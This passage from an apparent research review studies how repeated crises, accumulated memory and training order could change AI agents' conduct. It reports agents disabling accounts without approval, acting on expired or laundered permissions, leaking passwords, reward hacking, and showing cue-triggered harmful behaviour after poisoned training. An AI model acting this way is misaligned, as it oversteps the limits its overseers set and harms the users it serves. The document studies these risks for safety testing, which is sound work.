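No published experiment seems to have exposed current AI agents to a series of crises and measured how their response to the next one changes. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, test 17 language models for several kinds of learning that don't involve deliberately recalling a fact, but exclude habituation and sensitization, which they consider less relevant to current agents' decisions.

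Their closest test checks whether a model avoids an action after seeing it lead to failure. The model reads four turns that link a cue to a bad outcome, then two turns of unrelated conversation, and then the cue appears again. Such a test can show whether a model learns that a cue predicts a bad outcome, but not whether it would react less to that outcome after 50 occurrences.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best related evidence on memory. It examines whether an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates memories of ordinary work, with no attacker involved. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might store the details of one patient's diabetes treatment and later include them in a reply to another diabetic patient.

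Counting mistakes over time would not answer the question. When the researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, total violations rose for agents with and without memory. The company was approaching collapse, and its emails were becoming more sensitive.

The researchers therefore varied only the memory and used the same 40 test messages, or probes, throughout. They reset an agent, replayed the first part of its history and saved the resulting memory. They then gave the agent the probes without letting it store anything from them. They repeated this with 200 more interactions in the replayed history each time, which gave them a curve of responses to the same probes.

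The same model also answered each probe without memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from the retrieved memory. Another language model judged whether the answers were safe.

The office agents worked in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registry and Enron mailboxes. Each simulated history contained about 4,000 interactions. The eight memory designs ranged from a short record of recent messages to systems that summarised old material or searched the whole history.

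With most designs, violations became more common as the history grew. In the simulated workplaces, the designs that searched widely or kept material longest reached memory-induced violation rates of about 30–50%. The short-term design, which favoured recent messages, stayed at roughly 10–20%. Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to do worse, because a summary can combine details that were safe separately. Rates were lower in the Enron mailboxes, but the trend was similar.

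These rates do not predict how often deployed agents would fail, because the researchers chose probes that had caused at least one design to fail in a pilot run. A random sample of probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge was also too strict. In a check of 855 pairs of answers, it flagged 161 memory-induced violations, and a human reviewer agreed with only 81.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors raise the whole curve equally and so cannot explain its slope. This is plausible but not certain, because the judge wrongly flagged 112 answers written with memory and only 35 written without it. Its errors might therefore also increase as the memory grows.

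The researchers then shuffled the histories to test whether order mattered, first by rearranging blocks of 50 interactions while keeping the order within each block, and then by shuffling every interaction individually. The upward trend largely persisted in both cases, although the full shuffle substantially lowered the violation rate for a design that stores memories in a tree. The contents of the memory therefore mattered more than their order. However, the histories contained no crises, so the experiment did not test whether the order of crises matters.

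The last experiment used agents that can run code and work with files, on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. In one example, an agent writes a script to check a service and saves a note about how to run it. When it later follows the note, it exposes a password. The researchers planted unique strings in place of real passwords and searched the agent's replies, files and tool calls for them, so they could detect leaks without a judge. They tested 20 such tasks after adding 0 to 20,000 tokens of routine developer work to the agent's memory.

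In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposures became more common as memory grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. None of the agents flagged its own unsafe behaviour.

The paper proposes two explanations: a longer memory dilutes attention to safety instructions, and routine work with settings and services makes handling passwords seem normal. The second is closer to habituation. But the added text lengthened the memory and was also full of such work, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Testing an equal amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as travel bookings, would help separate them.

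The main implication for a crisis trial is that even a long, uneventful history can change an agent's behaviour. If an agent handles breaches worse after 1,000 tasks that included 50 crises, the other 950 tasks may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the crises, testers would need to compare that agent with one that had done 1,000 tasks with crises at their natural rate.

### Trading agents that became more cautious

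In a simulated market, agents appeared to become more careful as reports of their risky decisions accumulated. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, had five models make 52 weekly decisions about a stock index, Bitcoin and Ethereum, using historical prices. A separate risk system reduced or blocked positions that broke its limits. Before each decision, the models read reports of these interventions and a summary of past failures.

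In the first 13 weeks, the risk system intervened every week for all five models. In the last 13, it intervened in ten weeks for four of the models and in nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent habituated to the reports would more likely have kept proposing positions that were too large.

But the reports may not have caused the improvement. When Xue ran the models without them, every model again proposed smaller positions at the end than at the start. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, the reduction was larger without the reports. The models could still see market prices and their own portfolios, which may have been enough to make them cautious.

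A further experiment comes closer to testing repeated false alarms. When trading was going reasonably well, Xue gave three of the models false reports of serious risk violations. All three ended up proposing smaller positions than they did with true reports. The paper gives each model's exposure late in the run and its change since the early period, so the early effect can be calculated too. Exposure here means the total size of the proposed positions as a percentage of the portfolio:

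| Model | Early reduction in exposure with false reports | Late reduction in exposure with false reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6 points | 13.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 points | 10.0 points |

The false alarms made less difference later on, especially for GPT-5.5. The models may have started to discount reports after repeated false alarms, but by then they had also become more cautious in the comparison runs with true reports, which would narrow the gap even if they took every false alarm seriously. With only one run per model and type of report, chance could also account for some of the change.

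## How emergency conduct can become an agent's default values

An agent can take the 50th breach as seriously as the first and still carry its emergency conduct into ordinary work. In a crisis, the agent may be right to act without approval or to withhold information from someone who could be the attacker. If it keeps doing these things when nothing is wrong, it has crisis-normalized values, meaning priorities or exceptions that fit emergencies but have become its defaults.

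No published experiment seems to have put agents through repeated crises and tested whether their emergency conduct became their default values. The closest experiments involve refunds, personal preferences, temporary goals and harmful advice, so any conclusion about crises is an inference from them.

### From exception to default

Suppose the agent in the running example needs approval before it disables anyone's account. An exception to that rule could become a default in four steps:

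1. During a breach at 3 a.m., nobody answers the agent's request for approval, so it disables a stolen account on its own.
2. The breach stops, and the testers rate the agent's work highly.
3. The agent writes a note advising itself to disable suspicious accounts at once, because waiting for approval costs time. The note leaves out the breach and the unanswered request. (If the agent's model trains on its own work, the high rating could strengthen the behaviour without any note.)
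4. Weeks later, an employee logs in from a hotel. The agent finds the note and disables the account, although the security team is at work and a short delay would do no harm.

Any step in this chain can fail to happen. The agent may wait for approval even during the breach, or its note may keep the conditions. But surplus crises make it more likely that every step happens at least once, and event weights can't remove the resulting notes. If one crisis in 20 leaves a note without its conditions, about 5% of agents will have such a note after 1,000 natural tasks, compared with 92% after a trial with q = 0.05.

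The best example of a rewarded exception becoming a default is a simulated customer service agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). Shao, Ren and colleagues ran the agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. This was one collapse in one model, but it shows how a single event can abruptly change an agent's behavior.

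Shao and colleagues also gave seven models 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a manually written record of past actions and the feedback on them. No model acted unsafely without the records, but with them the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. One medical agent advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

An agent may also mistake an expired emergency permission for a current one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found methods for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "time drift" when the effects of a one-off task outlast the task.

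Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured how often this leads to unauthorised actions. One model turned a history of permissions, changes and cancellations into a memory, and a second model handled later requests using only that memory. Averaged over procurement, cybersecurity and finance, the second model carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests when the first updated structured records a little at a time, and 0.8% when the first read the whole history at once. If the memory wrongly permitted an action, the second model took it 99% of the time. After the researchers corrected the memory, the second model took the unauthorised action once in 390 trials.

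Mentioning an old permission sometimes revived it. In procurement histories where later messages repeated a cancelled or narrowed permission twice, the memory allowed 17.5% of unauthorised requests, compared with 0.5% when no message repeated it. Four repetitions were no worse than two. Incident reports from a crisis trial could also revive old permissions by mentioning them.

Cerruti and colleagues also tested whether an agent would treat its own past conduct as permission. After each request, they added a line to the history recording what the agent had done. Over three rounds, the models writing the memories created 171 permissions based only on these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. But unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while agents carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer of the requests they were allowed to fulfil.

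### Belief, habit and changed priorities

An agent that disables an employee's account without approval may believe that a breach is likely, may be repeating a response to a familiar alert, or may have stopped caring much about approval. A simple rule shows how these differ. Suppose the agent skips approval when

P × H > A

where P is the chance of an emergency, H is the harm that acting at once would prevent, and A is the importance it gives to approval. With H = 10 and A = 1, it skips approval whenever P is above 10%.

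In the earlier example of a login from an unfamiliar country, an agent with an accurate estimate put the chance of a crisis at 2%, and one with an inflated estimate put it at 34%. The agent with the inflated estimate would therefore skip approval even though its priorities had not changed. If the trial had instead reduced A to 0.1, the agent would skip approval whenever it put the chance of a crisis above 1%, so it would skip approval even with the accurate estimate. An agent acting from habit doesn't compare an estimate with a threshold. It sees an alert that looks like the ones before earlier breaches and repeats what it did then.

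Testers could tell these apart by holding the stated danger fixed while varying the cues and the stakes. They would give each test task to a separate copy of the saved agent, so that the test itself teaches it nothing. In every task, the security team has confirmed that there is no breach, and the instructions state that disabling an account requires approval. Half the tasks imitate the trial's crises, with the same alert format and wording, while the other half look routine. Within each half, waiting for approval sometimes costs nothing and sometimes means missing a deadline. The table gives the expected change compared with an agent that met crises at their natural rate:

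| Explanation | Crisis cues, no cost to waiting | Crisis cues, deadline at risk | No cues, no cost to waiting | No cues, deadline at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New belief about danger | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Habit | More exceptions | More exceptions | No change | No change |
| Changed priorities | Little change | More exceptions | Little change | More exceptions |

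The predictions for belief assume that the agent accepts the security team's statement. Testers should check this by asking other copies of the agent how likely a breach is. They should also repeat the approval rule in every task, because otherwise an agent that wrongly remembers having permission could look like one whose priorities have changed.

Asking the agent about its values would be a poor substitute for this test. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable because it helps developers find the flaws. The model then defended this view when questioned directly and in debates. But when further training taught it to reward hack on coding problems, it also became more willing to do harm in unrelated situations, such as framing a colleague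 for misconduct, and ended up worse than models that had never seen the documents.

Jose and Stastny prevented most of this spread by stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable. An agent might likewise explain correctly that it may skip approval only in emergencies and still apply that exception in other situations, unless each example it learns from includes the justification for skipping approval.

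Habits can be hard to find because they may appear only with the right cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe contained fish. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers to general questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or malicious.

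Some of their other models learned from a mixture containing only 5% insecure code, the same share as crises in the running example. These models also showed the problem when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. Models trained entirely on insecure code kept the cue-dependent behaviour even after training on 10,000 further examples of good conduct. A long stretch of ordinary work after a crisis might hide an emergency habit in the same way.

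### Preferences in the wrong place

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show how readily a stored preference can affect tasks to which it doesn't apply. They gave eight models memories of a user's private life that reflected impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. They then gave the models professional tasks to carry out with software tools. For instance, an agent that remembers that the user skims novels might choose a quick check over a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.

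Across 105 scenarios, these memories changed 38–83% of the critical settings for the worse, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories of similar length and format. The effect persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. A memory system could likewise drop the conditions on an emergency exception and store it as a general instruction.

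Shared wording explains only part of the effect. When the researchers replaced words that appeared in both the memories and the tool settings with synonyms, the effect, measured against neutral memories, fell from 33 to 24 percentage points. In Llama-3.3-70B, the memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction, such as to be fast or thrifty, and reversing the shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. This looks more like a changed priority than a habit, although it may last only while the memory is in the agent's context.

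A small share of such memories produced nearly the full effect. If the same is true of crisis notes, deleting most of them would achieve little, and an agent that had been through one natural crisis might behave much like one that had been through 50. Oversampling would then matter mainly because it makes an agent far more likely to have at least one bad note.

These figures are for the worst case. Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario repeatedly to make the effect as large as possible, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary memories cause it.

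### Temporary goals and competing values

An emergency often has a clear end, after which the agent should return to normal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested a similar return in a simulated investment fund. The agents had instructions to minimise emissions until they reached a threshold, and then to maximise profit. The newer models recognised when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully return to the profit goal.

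More models had trouble when they took over from the older GPT-4o-mini, which had pursued the temporary goal for 32 steps and then continued for ten more. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal within ten steps. The others usually invested new money for profit but failed to sell the environmental holdings. Most did better when the temporary phase lasted only 16 steps.

The models could usually identify the right goal and invested new money accordingly, so their priorities may not have changed. They may just have failed to undo their earlier decisions. Similarly, an agent could leave emergency access rules in place after a breach without being any more willing to make new exceptions.

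Recovery also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents set the order of patients in a queue, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully when they took over after GPT-4o-mini's temporary phase.

An exception may become a default more easily if it serves something the model already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The agents then completed 12 tasks in files with comments urging them to break the rule. The researchers ran each condition ten times with each of three models.

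GPT-5 mini increasingly broke the efficiency rule for the sake of security, and did so in every run by the ninth task. It also broke a rule requiring it to keep user data identifiable, but it rarely broke rules that favoured security or privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency in two of the three value conflicts, but Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy under pressure to make the data more useful.

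Disabling an account without approval also breaks a rule for the sake of security, so models like GPT-5 mini may be especially prone to repeat it. Lying to a colleague during a breach goes against a model's training in honesty, so that exception might spread less easily. But the comments in these files put pressure on the agent throughout, and some resembled official notices, so an agent could reasonably have taken them for new instructions. An agent returning to routine work after a crisis would not be under that pressure.

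### How much harmful training it takes

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how much harmful material it takes to change a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways. The study trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. It then asked the models about unrelated matters, including whether they would take more resources or autonomy than a task required. The table shows the change in acceptable answers to these questions, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice:

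| Harmful share of training | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, this hid nearly all of the change until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the change was clear at 50%, but the 4.7-point drop at 25% was too small to distinguish from chance. Testers looking for changed priorities should therefore test the model with reasoning on and off.

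Kaplan also put 100 harmful exchanges into the prompt of the original Qwen model, written as if the model had given the answers itself. Its answers about resources and autonomy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of those it gave after 100 correct exchanges. This suggests that bad conduct in the prompt does not easily change a model's disposition. But Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, a setting that also hid a 30-point change in the model trained on 75% harmful advice. After the harmful exchanges, the model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of space, whereas it answered all of them after the correct exchanges.

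In a crisis trial with q = 0.05, crises make up 5% of the training examples, so at most 5% can show the agent handling a crisis badly. At that share, Kaplan detected no change with reasoning on and did not test with reasoning off. Dubiński and colleagues found harmful behaviour at 5%, but only after adding a cue from the training data, and Kaplan's questions about resources contained no medical cues. A small share of crises may therefore be more likely to create a habit that depends on a cue than to change the agent's priorities generally.

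The four-way test described earlier would need many tasks to detect either one. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered well. For models that answered less consistently, the smallest change it could reliably detect was roughly 6.5 to 11 points, and halving that would take four times as many questions.

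### Bad examples and good exceptions

Training on harmful advice is a poor proxy for training on well-handled crises, because bad medical advice is wrong in every setting, while disabling a stolen account during a breach may be right. The breach provides a legitimate reason for the action, and such reasons can change what a model learns. Earlier researchers found no wider harm in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that GPT-4.1, trained in this way, gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled its training data. A legitimate reason may therefore limit how far emergency conduct spreads without confining it entirely to emergencies.

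Training on good examples can also have side effects. In Kaplan's study, training on only correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they suggest that more training alone could make an agent less cautious after a crisis trial, whatever it learned from the crises.

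### Why learning on the job could change values further

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from a series on agents that keep learning after release, argues that developers will have less control over what these agents become. Developers can choose training tasks carefully, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. In a crisis trial, the testers choose the rewards, and if they reward only speed, the agent may learn to value speed over getting approval.

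The post also discusses value systematization, in which an agent comes to see several of its values as special cases of a simpler one. Conflicts between goals could prompt this, and an agent with memory could save its conclusion. Many crises create such conflicts by forcing the agent to choose between following a rule and preventing harm. After 50 of them, it might conclude that seeking approval mattered only as a way to prevent harm. It could then stop seeking approval whenever it felt sure of its own judgement, even in tasks that look nothing like a breach. If several agents shared a memory, the conclusion could spread to agents that had never faced a crisis.

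These arguments are about possible changes, not observed ones. According to the post, the risks are much greater when updates are unlimited and unreadable, as changes to a model's weights often are.

### Reasons to expect the defaults to hold

Developers train models to keep a stable character, and some evidence suggests this works. In the investment simulation, every newer model that Menon and colleagues tested kept to its profit goal through 30 steps of pressure to abandon it, apart from minor fluctuations. Urgency also did little to make agents break rules. When Cerruti and colleagues added messages stressing urgency and high stakes, the rate of unauthorised actions barely changed in procurement and cybersecurity and rose by six percentage points in finance. The share of legitimate requests that agents carried out fell by 16–26 points, perhaps partly because the messages also recommended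 a different action.

Agents that rarely make exceptions, even under pressure, have few exceptions to learn from. According to the post on continual learning, character training will probably improve, and developers could repeat a little of it every day for agents whose model weights keep changing. But the models in the study by Shao and colleagues behaved safely until they received a record of rewarded shortcuts, so an agent whose character is stable without memories may not stay that way once it has them.

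Explicit emergency rules could also help. An operator can specify who may declare an emergency, which exceptions it allows and when they end, and can tell the agent to treat old notes as information rather than rules. Shao and colleagues tried an instruction of this kind, which reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4% of cases.

Cerruti and colleagues told the models that maintained the memories to record a permission only if an authorised approver had given it. In procurement, the rate of unauthorised actions fell to 8.5%, compared with 26.6% without the instruction, and in finance it fell to 11.8%, compared with 45.9%. In cybersecurity the rate rose from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the instruction increased the number of malformed updates, which the system rejected, leaving old permissions in place. Rebuilding the memory from the full history at regular intervals was more reliable and cut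 the average rate across the three fields from 27.7% to 4.3%. But this works only if the original history shows that the permission was temporary, and in a crisis trial that history would still contain every surplus crisis.

How well safeguards work also depends on the type of task. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents misleading memories, including past successes without their warnings. When Qwen3-235B answered questions on subjects such as health and finance, it gave unsafe answers 76.9% of the time in the first round. A safety prompt reduced this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20.4%. When the agent had to use software tools, the corresponding figures were 77.1%, 74.7% and 69.5%. Emergency conduct usually involves taking action, so the tool-use results are probably the better guide.

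Agents can also learn restraint from crises. In a staged crisis, an agent might learn that the approver replies within two minutes, or that an account it disabled in haste belonged to a surgeon in the middle of an operation. The trading agents described earlier became more cautious as reports of their risky decisions accumulated, but they also did so without the reports.

Feedback probably has a large influence on which lesson an agent learns. When simulated users rewarded shortcuts and criticised caution, Qwen3-235B's rate of unsafe answers to questions in the third round was 83.1%, compared with 76.9% without the feedback. Xie and colleagues did not test the opposite kind of feedback, so it is uncertain whether rewarding caution would make agents safer. It could also make them too cautious. An agent that had learned from 50 staged crises that haste does harm might wait for approval while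 a real breach spread.

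## How the timing and clustering of crises matter

The same crises can affect an agent differently depending on when they happen, but event weights depend only on the type of event. Suppose testers put ten crises into 1,000 tasks, when the natural rate is one in 1,000. Each crisis gets a weight of 0.1, whether the ten come at the start, at regular intervals or at the end.

Under the rule from the running example, each crisis permanently adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the agent needlessly escalates an ordinary task. Ten crises at the start of the trial would lead to about 20 needless escalations during the trial, ten spread evenly would lead to about 11, and ten at the end would lead to none. But all three agents would finish the trial with the same 2% chance of needlessly escalating the next ordinary task.

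### A memory that fades

That rule assumes that the agent never forgets. Suppose instead that each crisis leaves a memory trace of one unit, which halves every 50 tasks. The total strength of the traces after task n is

M(n) = Σ 2^(−(n − k)/50)

where the sum runs over every task k, up to n, that was a crisis.

One agent meets ten crises in a row, in tasks 1 to 10, while another meets ten spaced 100 tasks apart, in tasks 1, 101 and so on up to 901. The second agent's trace loses three quarters of its strength between crises, so it peaks at about 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1.33 units. The first agent's trace barely fades between crises and reaches 9.4 units.

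Now suppose an agent writes a standing rule to alert the security team about every unfamiliar login once its trace reaches 3 units. The first agent writes the rule after its fourth crisis, while the second never does. But if testers measure the trace itself, their verdict depends on the date of the test:

| Measured after task | Ten crises in a row | One crisis every 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.88 |
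| 100 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| 510 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.34 |

By task 510, 500 tasks after the burst, its trace has almost vanished, but the spaced series still leaves a trace of at least 0.33 units, even just before the next crisis. The burst would appear to have the greater effect in a test after task 10 but the smaller effect in a test after task 510. Testers who looked for the standing rule would find it only in the first agent both times, because a written rule does not fade.

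The spaced series shows the stronger trace at task 510 only because that agent has just had another crisis. If testers waited until 500 tasks after each agent's last crisis, the burst would show the stronger trace, at 0.009 units versus 0.001. Testers therefore have to decide whether to compare agents at the same task number or after the same recovery period.

Oversampling shortens the recovery periods between crises. At the injected rate of 0.05, a crisis comes every 20 tasks on average instead of every 1,000. A trace keeps 76% of its strength over 20 tasks, but only about a millionth over 1,000. The average total settles at about 3.6 units in the trial, compared with 0.07 in deployment, so nearly every trial agent would write the rule. Spacing the 50 crises evenly would not prevent this, because the total would still pass 3 units at the fifth crisis. Compressing months into a day causes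 a similar problem if forgetting depends on elapsed time instead of the number of tasks. For example, a memory system that deletes notes after 30 days would delete none during the trial.

The halving rule is invented, and real forgetting may be slower. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) gives a formula from computer models of human memory, in which the strength of a memory is

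B = log(Σ w_j · t_j^(−d))

Here t_j is the time since the j-th occurrence, w_j is that occurrence's weight, and d sets the speed of forgetting. With d = 0.5 and equal weights, the sum for the burst would still be about 9% of its peak after 500 tasks, compared with 0.1% under the halving rule. The paper also adjusts the weights so that each occurrence only brings the memory back to a preset level. The tenth crisis in a row would then add very little, because the memory would already be strong.

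### Spaced and massed repetition

This adjustment reflects the spacing effect, in which people and animals usually remember something better when its repetitions are spread out than when they come close together. *The right time to learn* (2016), a review of the biology, reports that spacing also helps rats learn that a signal they fear has become harmless. If agents worked the same way, a batch of harmless logins immediately after a burst of crises might reduce their caution less than the same logins spread over several weeks. This is speculative, and not all AI memory systems show a spacing effect.

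*The Price of Meaning* (2026) compared how well four kinds of memory retained repeated items:

| Type of memory | Massed repetitions | Widely spaced repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database, which searches by similarity of meaning | 36% | 90% |
| Graph of linked memories | 92% | 99.6% |
| The model's context | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword search | 100% | 100% |

Spacing worked better in the vector database because the experiment added noise to stored items as they aged. The massed copies were all about 30 days old, while the spaced ones included a newer copy. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) found an even larger gap in a similar test, 99.4% to 23.0%, but notes that the effect depends on the amount of noise and may only reflect the age of the latest copy. An ordinary database does not add noise to its entries over time, so testers should not assume it would behave this way. In the model's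 context, the text between spaced repetitions pushed the item out of reach.

There is less evidence on spacing repeated examples during a neural network's training. *Right Time to Learn* (2025) uses spacing, but for knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another.

### Early and late examples in training

More is known about how an example's position in training affects a model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, replacing some passages with 7,814 documents at known points. They compared the result with the released model, which had otherwise seen the same data in the same order, and measured each document's effect by how much more probable its text became.

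Documents that appeared in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Yet in the final model, a document's effect depended only weakly on when it had appeared. Early documents appeared when each update changed the model more, but their effects also had longer to fade. Anyone who tested only the final model could conclude that timing hardly mattered, and would miss the much larger effect the early documents once had.

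In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted texts at different stages in the training of six models. They found that a model can forget a text if it does not keep seeing it, and they advise developers to place sensitive material early in training. Models also memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through more training data. This is a reason to doubt that 50 crises among 1,000 tasks would affect a model's weights in the same way as 50 among 50,000.

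Earlier examples may sometimes have more influence than later ones. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a possible primacy effect, in which book passages from the first 9 trillion tokens of training seemed to leave a stronger memory than passages from the next 3 trillion. The evidence is weak because the models showed no verbatim memorisation in the main tests.

Experiments that vary timing can also unintentionally vary the amount of exposure. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that start receiving safety data at different points in a 600-billion-token run, and the models that start earlier also receive more of it. To isolate the effect of timing in a crisis trial, testers would have to keep the number of crises fixed.

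The order in which a model first learned examples can remain detectable in its internal activity, even after later training that treats them all alike. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six successive sets of facts about famous people under made-up names. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes of training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. These traces do not show that the model treated the early and late facts differently, but after some extra training, its answers about when it had learned a name were about 80% accurate.

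### When agents write, merge and drop notes

For agents that learn through notes, task order can determine whether memory helps or harms. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two memory systems on web-browsing tasks, mainly with GPT-5-mini. With one benchmark's tasks in their usual order, the ReasoningBank system raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, a gain that was not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points.

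The usual order tends to put easy tasks first, so an agent's early notes are more likely to come from work it did well. Memory also made repeated runs of the same experiment more variable in 17 of 24 comparisons, because early chance differences affected the notes the agent used later. A trial that opens with a burst of crises might therefore harm performance partly because it starts with hard tasks. But order seems to matter less for safety violations, since their rise largely persisted when Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the histories of their office agents.

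*The Past Is Prologue* (2026) argues that late tasks can also have a large influence on the final memory, because memory systems revise their notes mainly in response to the current task. A controller that rejected some of these revisions improved results on coding problems and made them less dependent on task order. In simulated household tasks, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 to task order and 1.1 to the randomness of the model's answers.

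Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, show that the order in which records arrive can determine which ones a memory system keeps. They gave a system the same dated records in forward and reverse order. It grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. Across 63 questions, the two orders left almost no records in common. Where a discarded record contained the answer, restoring it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna from 21% to 88%.

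An agent with this system might encounter nine real breaches and then a false alarm, and keep only the note about the false alarm. If the false alarm came first, it would keep a note about a breach, even though the event weights would be the same in both cases. However, Xu and colleagues designed this system to expose the problem. When they reversed the order for A-MEM, a published memory system, only its internal labels changed, and the answering model received the same text.

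The order in which an agent reads its notes can also matter. *MemComposer* (2026) found that rearranging the same notes changed which tasks an agent completed, although no order was best on average.

Memory systems with limited space also need a rule for what to forget. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compares six such rules, which would affect crisis notes differently. If the system deletes its oldest notes first, the notes from an early burst of crises will disappear almost all at once, while the latest notes from a spaced series will remain. If it deletes the least recently used notes first, a crisis note that the agent keeps consulting may stay indefinitely. If it summarises related notes, those from a burst may become one lasting summary.

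When an agent reviews its notes at fixed intervals, a small shift in the timing of crises can change whether it writes a rule. Suppose it reviews them every 100 tasks and writes a standing rule if it finds at least three crises since the last review. Four crises in tasks 97 to 100 would produce a rule, but four in tasks 99 to 102 would not, because two would fall on each side of the review.

Updates to the model's weights create a similar boundary. If the model trains every night on the day's work, a crisis just before the update can change the model by morning. A crisis just after the update affects only the context and notes until the next night, and if the trial ends before then, testers will see no effect on the weights.

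### Choices after a rare loss

An agent's response can also change within a few tasks of a crisis. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash in games where each player chose between two options 100 times. In one game, the safe option always paid nothing. The risky option paid one point 90% of the time and lost ten points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. After every choice, players saw the payoffs of both options.

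On average, people and models behaved similarly. People took the risky option 71% of the time, and the models took it 74–90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history. Both chose as if they gave the rare loss too little weight.

People and the models responded very differently to an individual loss. People were most willing to take the risk three rounds after a loss, and then gradually became more cautious. Earlier studies had also found this "wavy" pattern, which may come from people looking for patterns in the sequence. The models avoided the risky option in the round after a loss, but one round later the loss had almost no effect on their choices, even when every prompt listed the full history. On average across the games, 78–91% of the models' choices matched the option that had just paid more, compared with 67% of people's choices.

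If an agent responded to crises like this, it would seem very cautious when tested on the next task and unaffected by the crisis when tested one task later. But a rare event in these games came once in ten rounds and led only to a loss of points, and both models date from 2024.

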